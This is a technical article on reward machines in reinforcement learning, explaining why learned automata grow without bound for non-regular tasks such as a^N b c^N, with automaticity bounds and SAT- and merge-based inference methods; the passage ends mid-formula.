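# Learning Reward Machines for Non-Regular Tasks: Why the Learned Automaton Keeps Growing

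## Reward machines and the tasks no finite automaton can express

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. In the textbook version, the reward for a step depends only on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it reached. In many tasks, however, the reward should also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee and bring it to an office should be rewarded at the office only if it has already picked up coffee, which can't be determined from its position alone.

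A reward machine is a finite-state machine that supplies the missing memory. It reads an episode's high-level events one by one, updating its state and outputting a reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) set out the theory in *Reward Machines*, two years after they first proposed the device, and several groups have since written algorithms that infer such machines from an agent's experience. But some tasks that can be described in one line need an unbounded number of states, which no finite machine has. Classical automata theory identifies these tasks.

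### Labels, traces and machines

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a probability p(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

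*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) adds to this a finite set of propositions, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", and a labelling function L. L labels each transition (s, a, s′) with the set of propositions that are true on it. An episode therefore yields a label sequence, which together with the rewards received along it forms a trace. A label sequence is attainable if the environment can produce it with positive probability.

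The reward function in this labelled decision process is non-Markovian: it takes the whole trajectory as input, so a reward can depend on anything that has happened since the episode began. Non-Markovian rewards are much older than reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits decision processes with such rewards to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and input symbol. It reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

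A reward machine has the same structure but outputs numbers. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, it consists of a finite set U of states, an initial state, a transition function δ that maps a state and a label to the next state, and an output function σ that maps a state and a label to a reward. The coffee task in Toro Icarte and colleagues' office grid needs two working states and an end state. The machine stays in u0 until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to u1. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If the agent steps on one of the building's decorations while the machine is in either working state, the episode ends with no reward.

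Published definitions differ in how the machine assigns rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues let each state output a reward function over environment transitions, and they call the version that outputs plain numbers a simple reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) assigns a number to the pair of machine states before and after a step. For rewards that depend only on the labels, these choices slightly change the number of states but not which tasks the machine can express.

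DFAs and reward machines are also close to interchangeable when a task gives a reward of 1 whenever the label sequence so far belongs to some language, and 0 otherwise. A DFA becomes a reward machine if each transition into an accepting state gives a reward of 1. Converting a reward machine into a DFA at most doubles the number of states, because the DFA's state must also record whether the last transition gave a reward. A finite reward machine can therefore express such a task exactly when the language is regular.

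### The product of environment and machine

An agent that sees only the environment state cannot plan well for the coffee task, because the best move from a given corridor depends on whether it already has the coffee. It can instead plan over pairs (s, u) of environment state and machine state. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, δ(u, L(s, a, s′))) with probability p(s, a, s′), and the reward depends only on this transition between pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that the pairs form an ordinary MDP and that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in it as in the original problem. Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for each state and action, therefore converges to an optimal policy over these pairs under its usual conditions.

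Verifying the agent's behaviour requires working on the same pairs. To check whether a given policy can ever enter a certain room while carrying coffee, a safety engineer has to search the reachable pairs, because the grid cell alone does not record whether the agent has coffee. With a finite machine, that search always finishes and covers at most |S| × |U| pairs. Xu and colleagues' office world has 9 by 12 cells, so a machine with four states gives at most 432 pairs, and each state a learner adds to the machine adds up to 108 more.

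### When two histories need different states

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from 1957, gives the exact number of states a DFA needs to recognize a language. A continuation z separates two strings x and y if exactly one of xz and yz belongs to the language. Strings that no continuation separates fall into the same class. The theorem states that a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many classes, and that the smallest DFA for it has exactly one state per class.

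Separable histories need different states. If a DFA is in the same state after x as after y, it is also in the same state after xz as after yz, so it accepts both or rejects both. If z separates x from y, the DFA is wrong about one of them. Conversely, the classes themselves can serve as the states of a correct automaton. The symbol s leads from the class of x to the class of xs, and a class is accepting if its members belong to the language. The transitions are well defined because if z separated xs from ys, then sz would separate x from y, so x and y could not be in the same class.

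Two histories need different machine states exactly when some continuation earns a reward at its last step after one history but not after the other. This divides the coffee task's histories into three classes (no coffee yet, coffee in hand, episode over), one for each state of the machine described above.

The second half of the proof does not assume finiteness, so it gives every task a machine with one state per class, though there may be infinitely many classes. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) make a similar point about their formalism, in which a task description can store values such as a distance travelled. Such a description may have infinitely many states when unfolded into a state machine.

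### The counting task

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, illustrate such a task with LetterEnv, a small grid in which certain cells carry letters. The agent observes its position and the letter in its cell, if there is one. The cell that shows A changes to B after the agent has observed A N times, where N varies between episodes. The agent then has to observe B, followed by C exactly N times. With lowercase letters as labels, the rewarded sequences are a^N b c^N. N starts at 0 here, so a lone b also counts. Steps onto blank cells produce an empty label, which a machine can handle by staying in its current state, and the strings below omit these labels.

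This language is not regular, because the histories a^0, a^1, a^2 and so on all belong to different classes. For any two different numbers i and j, the continuation b c^i earns the reward after a^i, where the counts match, but not after a^j. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no finite reward machine gives the correct reward on all label sequences.

Suppose a reward machine has 50 states. The 51 histories from a^0 to a^50 cannot all lead to different states, so at least two of them, say a^17 and a^40, lead to the same one. After either history, the machine gives the same outputs for the same later inputs. It therefore either gives the reward after a^40 b c^17, which it should not, or fails to give it after a^17 b c^17. Adding states only means that this failure first appears with longer histories.

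After the b, the machine still needs memory, but only to keep track of how many c's are due. Two more are due after both aaabc and aab, so one state can serve for both. The number of c's due has no upper limit either.

Toro Icarte and colleagues had already noted that their machines cannot express counting how many times the agent has reached a state. Some counting is possible: a machine with two states can reward every second visit to a cell, and one with a handful of states can reward the fifth visit. But no reward machine can keep a count that can grow without limit and still affects later rewards.

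### Tasks that need a stack

In the counting task, the missing memory is a single number. Other tasks also need to store an order, and the usual example is balanced brackets. With only round brackets, a counter can track the current depth, which is enough. With both round and square brackets, the string ( [ ) ] has the right number of each kind but is still wrong, because each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. The natural memory for this is a stack, a list in which the machine adds and removes symbols at one end.

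*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more obviously practical version. An agent walks through a maze to a treasure and then has to leave by undoing its moves in reverse order. If it went up, up, right to reach the treasure, it must leave by going left, down, down. One intended use is search and rescue, where the way in is the only route known to be safe.

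The number of classes grows much faster here than in the counting task. If two outward routes, written as strings of moves, are different, exactly retracing the first earns the reward after the first route but nothing after the second, so each route needs its own state. There are 4^m strings of m moves, over a million for m = 10, whereas the counting task adds only one class for each further a. Varricchione and colleagues build reward machines with a stack for such tasks, and Bester and colleagues build theirs with counters. Both approaches make the product larger, which a later section discusses.

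Brafman and De Giacomo's regular decision processes (2019) let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on history but, like reward machines, cannot express the counting task. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) defines them by the condition that finite transducers, which are finite automata with output, can represent both functions. The dynamics may therefore depend on events from long ago, which an ordinary reward machine does not allow, but only through finitely many classes of history. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, note that regular decision processes have the same expressive power as finite-state MDPs.

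### Two cases that test the definition

If the designer of the counting task limits N to 1,000 and gives no reward for longer sequences, the task becomes regular, and a correct reward machine is easy to write down.

| State | What it stands for | On a | On b | On c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_0 | start | p_1 | end, reward 1 | end |
| p_i, for i from 1 to 999 | i a's so far | p_(i+1) | q_i | end |
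| p_1000 | 1,000 a's so far | end | q_1000 | end |
| q_k, for k from 2 to 1,000 | k c's still due | end | end | q_(k−1) |
| q_1 | one c still due | end | end | end, reward 1 |
| end | nothing more to earn | end | end | end |

That makes 1,001 states before the b, 1,000 after it and one at the end, for a total of 2,002. None can be removed, because for any two of them some continuation earns the reward from one and not from the other. A DFA needs one more state because it has to distinguish a completed sequence from a spoiled one, while the reward machine has already given the reward for the completed one and can use the same state for both. For a general cap K the count is 2K + 2. In the 108-cell grid the product now has up to 216,216 pairs, which is manageable for a computer but too many for a person to read through. A large regular task may look much like a non-regular one in practice,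 but it needs only finitely many states, so a machine learned from longer and longer examples will eventually stop growing.

In the other case, the task is still a^N b c^N for every N, but the environment can never produce more than K a's in an episode, perhaps because the A cell runs out. The task is non-regular by the definition, yet the machine in the table, with K in place of 1,000, is correct on every sequence the agent can produce.

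A finite machine can be right on all attainable sequences exactly when the sequences that are both attainable and rewarded form a regular language. This is because an environment with finitely many states is itself a kind of finite automaton that emits labels, so its attainable sequences form a regular language, and the intersection of two regular languages is regular. Even a tiny grid can fall on either side of this criterion. If sequences can contain at most K a's, only K + 1 of them are both attainable and rewarded, and any finite set is regular. If the agent can revisit the A cell without limit before going on to B and C, every a^N b c^N is attainable and no finite machine works.

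LetterEnv is a borderline case. Bester and colleagues describe N as uniformly distributed over the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists, so any program that runs the environment has to draw N in some other way. They also cap the length of every trajectory, which bounds the counter. Their remark that no reward machine expresses the task is correct for the reward function on all histories, but a large finite machine can express it on the histories that their bounded episodes can contain.

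Whether a reward machine is right on every attainable label sequence depends on both the machine and the environment, while regularity is a property of the task. Xu and colleagues note in a footnote that several reward machines can encode the reward function of one environment and may disagree on label sequences that the environment does not permit. In their driving experiment, the inferred machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable sequences.

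Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove for regular decision processes that if two candidate models give equal probability to every history a behaviour policy can generate, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them. A machine with a cap of K and a machine with a cap of 2K are two such candidates in an environment that stops at K. The difference matters once someone refills the A cell or moves the agent to a larger building with the same machine.

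### Why learn the machine at all

In most applications, a designer can't write the task in one line, as they can with the counting task, which is why it makes sense to learn it from examples. Xu and colleagues call it unrealistic in many practical situations to assume that the agent has the machine in advance, and they add that encoding a reward function as a machine can be hard even for someone who knows the function. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, make the same complaint about writing a machine or a labelling function by hand. The need is probably common, since *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that history-dependent tasks may be the norm in practice.

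A second motive is memory. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) learn machines for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In one environment, a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for every cookie eaten is always correct about the reward, but it is useless as memory because it does not track where the cookie might be. They therefore look for machines that help predict the agent's next observations. This distinction hardly arises in the counting task, because a machine already needs the count to give the correct rewards.

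Another hope for reward machines is that people can inspect them. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a black-box reward function doesn't show why it gives a reward. Xu and colleagues' machine for the right-of-way rules in their driving task has one state each for a car on a priority road, a car on an ordinary road, a car that has stopped at an intersection and a violation. A reader can compare it with the traffic code in a few minutes. The machine in the table above is also readable, but only because its states have names like "437 a's so far". A learner returns the same 2,002 states with arbitrary numbers as labels, so a reader has to find the pattern before checking it.

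## The fewest states needed to be right up to a given length

A learner only sees label sequences up to some length n, so its experience can show at most that a machine is right on all sequences up to that length. For the counting task, no finite machine is right on sequences of every length, but one exists for any given n, and the number of states it needs depends on n.

The automaticity of a language L at horizon n, or A_L(n), is the number of states in the smallest DFA that gives the right answer on every string of length at most n. Let Σ^≤n be the set of those strings, L(M) the language that a DFA M accepts, and |M| its number of states. Then

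A_L(n) = min { |M| : L(M) ∩ Σ^≤n = L ∩ Σ^≤n }.

M may do anything on longer strings. A machine that is right up to length n + 1 is also right up to length n, so A_L(n) never falls as n grows. Any learned DFA that is right on all strings up to length n must have at least A_L(n) states, whichever algorithm produced it. A learner that has seen only some of those strings can return a smaller DFA, but that DFA will be wrong on at least one of the strings the learner hasn't seen. *Automaticity II* (Pomerance, Robson and Shallit, 1995) defines the same quantity for machines that attach an output to each state, so it also covers tasks with several reward values.

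*Automaticity and Rationality* (Shallit, 2000) traces the measure to Trakhtenbrot, who studied a slightly different form of it in the 1960s. Around 1990, Dwork and Stockmeyer used it under the name "nonregularity". They showed that a probabilistic automaton that can move back and forth over its input needs at least 2^(n^b) expected steps to recognise a non-regular language with a fixed margin over chance, for infinitely many input lengths n, where b is a positive constant. *Automaticity* (Shallit and Breitbart, 1994) studied the measure under its present name.

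### Karp's theorem

If a task is regular, its minimal DFA is right on strings of every length, so A_L(n) never exceeds the size of that DFA. Conversely, suppose A_L(n) never exceeds some number k. A fixed alphabet allows only finitely many different DFAs with at most k states, and for each n at least one of them is right up to length n. One of them must therefore be right up to length n for infinitely many n, which makes it right on strings of every length, so the task is regular.

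For a non-regular task, A_L(n) grows without limit. Karp (1967), in *Some Bounds on the Storage Requirements of Sequential Machines and Turing Machines*, proved that if L is not regular, then A_L(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n.

The proof uses Moore's result that two DFAs with s and t states are equivalent if they agree on all strings of length up to s + t − 2. For each k, two of the s + t states belong to the same group if no string of length at most k is accepted from one and rejected from the other. At k = 0 there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time k increases by one, either some group splits or the grouping never changes again. There are at most s + t groups, so the last split happens by k = s + t − 2. If the DFAs agree on all strings up to that length, their start states are in the same group and stay there for every larger k, so the DFAs agree on all strings.

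Let n be a horizon at which the automaticity rises, so that A_L(n) > A_L(n − 1). Let M be a smallest DFA for horizon n, with s states, and M′ a smallest DFA for horizon n − 1, with t states, where t ≤ s − 1. Both are right up to length n − 1, so they agree on all strings up to that length. They must differ on some string of length n, because otherwise M′ would be right up to length n with fewer than A_L(n) states. By Moore's result, the shortest string on which they differ has length at most s + t − 2, so n ≤ s + t − 2 ≤ 2s − 3, which gives s ≥ (n + 3)/2. For a non-regular task the automaticity rises infinitely often, and the theorem follows. Shallit proves a similar theorem for a related measure in the same way.

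Shallit notes that the theorem becomes false if the 2 is replaced by anything smaller or the 3 by anything larger, so the bound cannot be improved. Glaister and Shallit, in *Automaticity III*, cite a context-free language whose automaticity is exactly (n + 3)/2, rounded down. The state count stops growing for regular tasks but repeatedly reaches at least half the horizon for non-regular ones, so logarithmic growth in n is impossible.

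The lower bound holds at infinitely many horizons but not necessarily at every one, so the state count can stay flat over a long stretch even when the task is not regular. For example, one variant of the counting task gives the reward only if N is a power of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on). From horizon 21 to horizon 200, a DFA with 23 states is enough, because the next rewarded sequence, with a hundred a's, has length 201. At horizon 201 the automaticity rises to at least 102, by the argument above.

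### Dissimilar strings

Karp's theorem gives one lower bound for all non-regular tasks. A bounded version of the Myhill–Nerode test can give the exact number of states for a particular task. Two strings x and y are dissimilar at horizon n if there is a continuation z such that xz and yz both have length at most n and exactly one of them belongs to L. Dissimilar strings need different states, for the same reason as in the unbounded test, so a set of pairwise dissimilar strings needs as many states as it has members.

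The largest such set has exactly A_L(n) members, a result that Glaister and Shallit credit to Kaneps and Freivalds. One way to find the set is to go through the strings in order of length and keep each one that is dissimilar to all those kept so far. The correctness of this method follows from the analysis of similarity in *Similarity Relations and Cover Automata* (Champarnaud, Guingne and Hansel, 2005).

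For the counting task at horizon 3, the procedure runs as follows.

- Keep the empty string.
- Keep a, because the continuation b earns the reward after the empty string but not after a.
- Keep b, the only string so far that is itself rewarded.
- Keep c. The continuation b separates it from the empty string, and bc separates it from a.
- Of the nine strings of length 2, keep ab, because c completes it. Drop the other eight. Only one more symbol fits within the horizon, and no single symbol earns the reward after any of them, nor after c.
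- Drop all strings of length 3. Only the empty continuation still fits, so abc is similar to b, and all the rest are similar to c.

Five strings remain, so the smallest DFA that is correct on every string up to length 3 has five states. The procedure needs the right answer for every string within the horizon. With three labels, there are 265,720 such strings at horizon 11 and about 1.27 trillion at horizon 25, so for longer horizons it is better to find the classes by reasoning.

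### The counting task in full

Let the horizon be n = 2m + 1, with m at least 1. The rewarded sequences within it are a^N b c^N for N from 0 to m. The natural classes of histories are these:

| Class | Shortest member | Number of classes | Shortest continuation that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| i a's seen, i from 0 to m | a^i | m + 1 | b c^i |
| i c's still owed, i from 0 to m | a^i b | m + 1 | c^i |
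| failed | c | 1 | none |

That makes 2m + 3 classes. No two of them can share a state if their shortest members can be separated within the horizon.

When i is smaller than j, the continuation b c^i separates a^i from a^j. It completes a^i, with total length 2i + 1, and turns a^j into a^j b c^i, which earns nothing and has length at most 2m. The continuation c^i separates a^i b from a^j b in the same way. For any i and j, c^j separates a^i from a^j b, because it completes a^j b, while a^i c^j contains no b. The continuation c^i separates the failed string c from a^i b, and b c^i separates it from a^i. The string c b c^i has length i + 2, which is at most m + 2 and fits within 2m + 1 when m is at least 1. At m = 0 it doesn't fit, and two states are enough instead of three.

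So a DFA needs at least 2m + 3 states. The machine tabulated earlier for the task capped at 1,000 a's has exactly that many if the cap is m and completed sequences have a separate accepting state. The shortest rewarded sequence it misses is a^(m+1) b c^(m+1), which has length 2m + 3. Hence A_L(2m + 1) = 2m + 3, and the same machine is still correct at horizon 2m + 2.

| Largest N within the horizon (m) | Horizon (2m + 1) | Fewest DFA states (2m + 3) | Fewest reward machine states (2m + 2) |
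|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| 50 | 101 | 103 | 102 |

Each additional *a* within the horizon requires two more states, one to record that it has occurred and one to record that its *c* has yet to occur. At horizon 101, Karp's bound allows as few as 52 states, so the number of states needed for the counting task grows about twice as fast as it must for a non-regular task.

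The last column is smaller by one because, as in the capped task, a reward machine that assigns rewards to its transitions needs no separate state for a completed sequence. This difference disappears if the reward depends only on the pair of machine states before and after a step, as in RM-VLM. A rewarded b and a failing c from the start state must then lead to different states, so the minimum is 2m + 3 again.

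### Equally small machines that disagree

The machine with a cap of m moves to the failed state when it reads one a too many. We call this the cut-off machine. The looping machine has the same states and transitions, except that it stays in the state for m a's when it reads another a.

For m = 5, the horizon is 11 and both machines have 13 states. After a sixth a, the looping machine is in the state for five a's, so it wrongly accepts a^6 b c^5, which has length 12, just past the horizon. Both machines are right on every string up to length 11 and have the same number of states, so neither data within the horizon nor a preference for the smaller machine can decide between them.

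Beyond the horizon, the looping machine accepts five c's after any number of a's greater than five, so an agent that had observed A nine times would get its reward four c's early. The cut-off machine never accepts anything after a sixth a. At length 12 the cut-off machine is still right and the looping machine is wrong. At length 13 both are wrong, because both reject a^6 b c^6. A learner with horizon 13 needs 15 states, and the choice between looping and cutting off comes up again at the seventh a.

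The choice exists because similarity within a horizon is not transitive. At horizon 11, a^5 is similar to a^6, because at most five more symbols fit after a^6 and no continuation that short leads to the reward from either string. For the same reason, a^6 is similar to c. But a^5 is not similar to c, since b c^5 separates them. So a^6 can share a state with either a^5 or c, but a^5 and c need different states. Champarnaud and colleagues call the relation semi-transitive: if x is similar to y and y is similar to z, x can fail to be similar to z only when y is longer than both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem allows continuations of any length, so its relation is transitive and the smallest DFA is unique up to the names of its states.

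Pomerance and colleagues remark that many different automata may attain the minimum. For the counting task the number can be worked out by checking each transition against the horizon. For every m from 2 upwards, exactly six transitions are free:

- From the state for m a's, an a or a c can each lead either to the failed state or back to the same state.
- From the state with m − 1 c's owed, an a or a b can each lead to the failed state or to the state for m a's.
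- From the state with m c's owed, an a or a b can each lead to any of four states: the failed state, the state for m a's, the state for m − 1 a's, or back to the same state.

The choices are independent, which gives 2^4 × 4^2 = 256 smallest machines, all of them right up to length 2m + 1. Five of the six free transitions matter only after the agent has spoiled the sequence, for example by observing a second b. The agent can take the sixth, the transition on a further a, while it is still doing the task correctly.

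For a regular task, longer data would eventually be enough to identify the task. If the task has a 13-state DFA, then by Moore's result any 13-state DFA that agrees with it on all strings of up to 24 symbols is correct at every length. The counting task has no such length, because by horizon 24 no 13-state machine is still correct.

### Related counts that are easy to confuse with automaticity

A DFA that is right up to length n may still accept longer strings. Accepting exactly the rewarded strings of length up to n is a stricter requirement, but it doesn't change the number of states needed for the counting task. The cut-off machine already meets it, since it is the only one of the 256 that accepts exactly the sequences with N up to m.

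For other tasks the gap is large. One example is the language of strings over 0 and 1 that contain equally many of each. Shallit gives its automaticity as n + 1. At horizon 100, a machine with 101 states arranged in a circle is enough. It moves one step clockwise on 0 and one step counterclockwise on 1, and it accepts in the starting state. A difference of 101 between the number of 0s and 1s would also lead back to the starting state, but no string within the horizon has a difference that big. A DFA that must also reject every string longer than 100 needs 2,602 states, because it has to track the remaining length as well as the difference.

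Automata theorists use this saving to store finite languages compactly. If the longest word in a finite language has length l, a cover automaton for the language is a DFA that is right on all strings of length up to l and may accept longer ones. To look up a word, a program runs the automaton and checks that the word is no longer than l. Champarnaud and colleagues credit the idea to Câmpeanu, Sântean and Yu (2001). They list several algorithms for minimizing a cover automaton, the fastest of which takes time proportional to k log k for k states. *On the Hopcroft's minimization algorithm* (2007) states that a cover automaton is minimal exactly when its states are pairwise dissimilar. A learner can also infer cover automata by queries, as discussed in the section on L*-style learning.

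A minimal cover automaton for the rewarded strings within horizon n does not always have A_L(n) states, because the length l of the longest rewarded string may be smaller than n. In the counting task at horizon 12, the longest rewarded string has length 11, so the looping machine for m = 5 is a valid cover automaton even though it is wrong on a string of length 12. The two minimum sizes are still equal here, but fewer of the 256 machines qualify at horizon 12.

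The counts so far assume that the machine must be right on every string over the alphabet. If it only has to be right on attainable sequences, fewer states may be enough. Suppose the environment always produces some number of a's, then one b, then only c's. Because a's come only before the b and c's only after it, one state can stand for both "i a's seen" and "i c's owed", for each i from 1 to m. An a raises i by one, a c lowers it by one, and the b leaves it unchanged.

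This machine also needs an accepting state for a complete sequence and a rejecting start state. The start state can serve as the failed state, because only c's can follow a failure. The total is m + 2, which is the minimum because the histories a^0 to a^m still need m + 1 different states, all rejecting, and there must be an accepting one. At horizon 101 the machine has 52 states instead of 103.

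The smaller machine is, however, wrong on sequences that this environment cannot produce. For example, it accepts aacc, which has no b. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot reach C before observing B, but in a building where it can, the machine rewards the agent for skipping a step. The smaller machine also still needs one more state for each additional a, unless the environment also limits the number of a's.

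### How fast other tasks grow

The counting task has only m + 1 rewarded strings within horizon 2m + 1. Glaister and Shallit quote a general result that A_L(n) is at most 2 plus the total length of all rewarded strings within the horizon. For the counting task at horizon 101, this bound is 2,603, far above the true value of 103, but it means a task with few rewarded strings cannot need exponentially many states.

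The number of states grows faster when a task requires remembering several numbers. For each k, Glaister and Shallit construct a language whose automaticity grows like n^k. Each string in the language lists k numbers and then repeats the list, with each number written as a run of 0's followed by a 1. For two numbers, their bounds imply that between 1,225 and 3,774 states are needed at horizon 101.

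When a task depends on the order of many events, the growth can become exponential. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of marked palindromes, which consist of a word w of 0's and 1's, a marker x, and then w reversed. As in the counting task, the machine's state has to record the word so far before the marker and the symbols still required after it. If W is the number of different words of length up to m, the machine needs W states before the marker, W after it and one for failure, or 2W + 1 in total.

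The counting task is the case with one symbol to remember, where W is m + 1. With two symbols, W is 2^(m+1) − 1, so the total is 2^(m+2) − 1. This total holds for m ≥ 2. At m = 1, the smallest DFA has six states because it doesn't need a separate failure state.

| Horizon | Counting task | Marked palindromes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 13 | 127 |
| 25 | 27 | 16,383 |
| 101 | 103 | about 4.5 × 10^15 |

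At horizon 11, a learner could still return the smallest machine for either task. At horizon 101, the smallest machine for marked palindromes has too many states for any computer to store as a table, although the rule fits on one line. Glaister and Shallit show that the most states any language over two labels can need to be right up to length n is on the order of 2^n/n. They also construct context-free languages that need 2^(n(1−ε)) states, up to a constant factor, for any ε above zero.

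The choice of labels can make the same kind of difference. Another of Glaister and Shallit's examples has three events, 0, 1 and 2. A string belongs to the language if 2 occurs once and the number of events after it is a power of two. A machine only has to count the steps since the 2, so its size grows linearly with the horizon, and at horizon 96 it needs no more than 67 states. Suppose instead that the labelling function reports 2 as 1, and a reported string is rewarded if it could have come from a string in the original language. Any 1 could then be the event that matters, so the machine has to track where many of them occurred. Glaister and Shallit's lower bound at horizon 96 is then 2^32 states (more than four billion).

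## Inferring the smallest machine that fits the traces

Finding the smallest machine for a horizon, as above, requires the correct output for every string within that horizon, but a learning agent has only the traces of its own episodes. Passive inference means finding a smallest reward machine consistent with a finite set of traces, meaning that it outputs exactly the recorded reward at every step of every trace. The learner is passive because it can't choose a string and ask for its rewards, as the L*-style learners in the next section can.

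A tree-shaped machine with a separate state for every prefix of every trace reproduces any sample whose traces don't contradict each other, but it only memorises the sample. Minimising the number of states makes the learner reuse them, so what it infers from one history also applies to others.

### The JIRP loop

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm JIRP, short for "joint inference of reward machines and policies". It starts with any hypothesis and an empty sample, then repeats the following steps.

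1. The agent runs an episode of fixed length. It keeps one table of action values for each state of the hypothesis, and it mostly takes the best action in the table for the current state, with an occasional random action to explore.
2. The algorithm compares the rewards along the episode with the outputs of the hypothesis. If they agree at every step, the next episode begins.
3. If they differ anywhere, the trace is a counterexample and goes into the sample, where it stays.
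4. A solver looks for a machine with one state that is consistent with the whole sample, then for one with two states, then three, and stops at the first success.
5. This machine becomes the new hypothesis. The agent starts new value tables for its states and goes back to step 1.

The solver in step 4 is a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. For each number of states k, JIRP writes a formula that has a solution exactly when some k-state machine is consistent with the sample. The solution specifies the machine. Because the search goes up from k = 1, the first machine it finds is a smallest one.

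Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, spell out an encoding modelled on JIRP's. Their learner infers a DFA for the hidden cause of a change in the environment, but most of the formula also applies to reward machines. One group of variables records which state each label leads to from each state, and another records which state the machine is in after each prefix of each stored trace. The formula requires exactly one next state for each state and label, and requires the recorded states to follow the transitions. A reward machine needs a third group of variables for the reward at each state and label, and these rewards must match the traces.

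Suppose the sample contains b with reward 1 and abc with rewards 0, 0, 1. The formula for k = 1 has no solution, because the single state would have to give a reward of 1 for b in the first trace and 0 for b in the second.

### The loop on the counting task

Suppose the initial hypothesis is a one-state machine that never gives a reward, and the agent completes the task first with N = 0, then with N = 1, 2 and 3. Each success is a counterexample.

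| Traces in the sample | Numbers of states ruled out | States in the new hypothesis | Its error on the next success |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | none | 1 | rewards the b in abc |
| b, abc | 1 | 2 | rewards the first c in aabcc |
| b, abc, aabcc | 1, 2 | 3 | rewards the second c in aaabccc |
| b, abc, aabcc, aaabccc | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | rewards the third c in aaaabcccc |

The last column lists the errors of one family of smallest machines. Like the smaller machine in the previous section, these machines keep a single count, starting from 0, for both the a's seen and the c's still required. They give the reward for a b when the count is 0 and for a c when it is 1. An a at the highest count changes nothing, and neither does a c at 0.

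The solver could return a different machine of the same size, with different errors, but not a smaller one. As before, a^i and a^j need different states when i and j differ, and any sample that contains both successes forces this. Successes with N from 0 to m therefore require m + 1 states. The next success is a counterexample to whichever machine the solver picked, because no machine of that size fits both it and the earlier successes.

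The four-state hypothesis is also wrong about much shorter sequences, such as ac, which it rewards. If the agent can reach C before B, it will eventually produce such traces, and they will require more states. Adding the unrewarded traces ac, cc, abb and cbc to the successes b and abc raises the minimum from two states to four, the full number for horizon 3. Once the sample determines the rewards of every sequence up to length 7, the hypothesis has eight states. Incorrect letter orders account for half of these states, but they require new ones only when the counts also rise.

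### Why the search is hard, and a faster substitute

Given a sample and a number k, Xu and colleagues ask whether there is a machine with at most k states that is consistent with the sample. They note that this problem is NP-complete, by a result Gold proved for regular languages in 1978. Checking a proposed machine against the sample is quick, but no known algorithm finds a consistent machine in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

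The difficulty comes from gaps in the sample. If the sample contains every string up to the horizon, comparing strings as in the previous section yields a smallest machine in time polynomial in the size of the sample, although that size grows exponentially with the horizon. When strings are missing, the learner has to guess which histories can share a state, and it may discover that a guess cannot work only after making many others that depend on it.

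Because SAT solving doesn't scale to large problems, Xu and colleagues also give a polynomial-time variant, RPNI-RM. It adapts RPNI (Regular Positive Negative Inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992. RPNI-RM first builds the tree machine for the sample. It then tries to merge pairs of states, along with any other states that must merge to keep the machine deterministic. It keeps a merge if the result is still consistent with the sample and undoes it otherwise. When there are no merges left to try, it sends every missing transition to a sink state with a fixed output.

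For the successes with N = 0 to 3, the tree has 14 states. If the algorithm takes them in order of length and then alphabetically, the following happens:

- The state after a can't merge with the start state, because b earns the reward at the start and not after a.
- The states after aa and aaa can't merge with any earlier state in the row of a's either. They give the wrong reward within a few labels.
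- Every other state merges with one of these four. For example, the state after aab merges with the state after a, since the sample never shows a c directly after a.

The merged machine has four states, as few as the SAT search finds. But in the sample, aaa is never followed directly by another a or by c, so the algorithm adds a sink state for these transitions and returns a five-state machine. The machine also rewards a lone c and every b in bbb, because no trace in the sample contradicts this.

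On other samples the excess can be larger. The algorithm never undoes a merge, so an early merge that the sample allows can block better ones later. Without minimality, the convergence proof below no longer applies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the policies usually still converge in practice. All their experiments used the merging algorithm, so the results are evidence for the heuristic but don't test the theorem.

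Two other changes save time while keeping the guarantee. JIRP can collect counterexamples over a fixed number of episodes before it infers a new machine. It can also copy value tables from states in the old hypothesis to states in the new one that produce the same rewards on all future label sequences. Copying helps little in the counting task, because a state whose reward depends on a newly discovered count has no equivalent in the old machine.

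### How long the episodes must be

Let |M| be the number of states in the environment and |A| the number of states in the true reward machine. Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy if every episode has at least

2^(|M|+1) (|A| + 1) − 1

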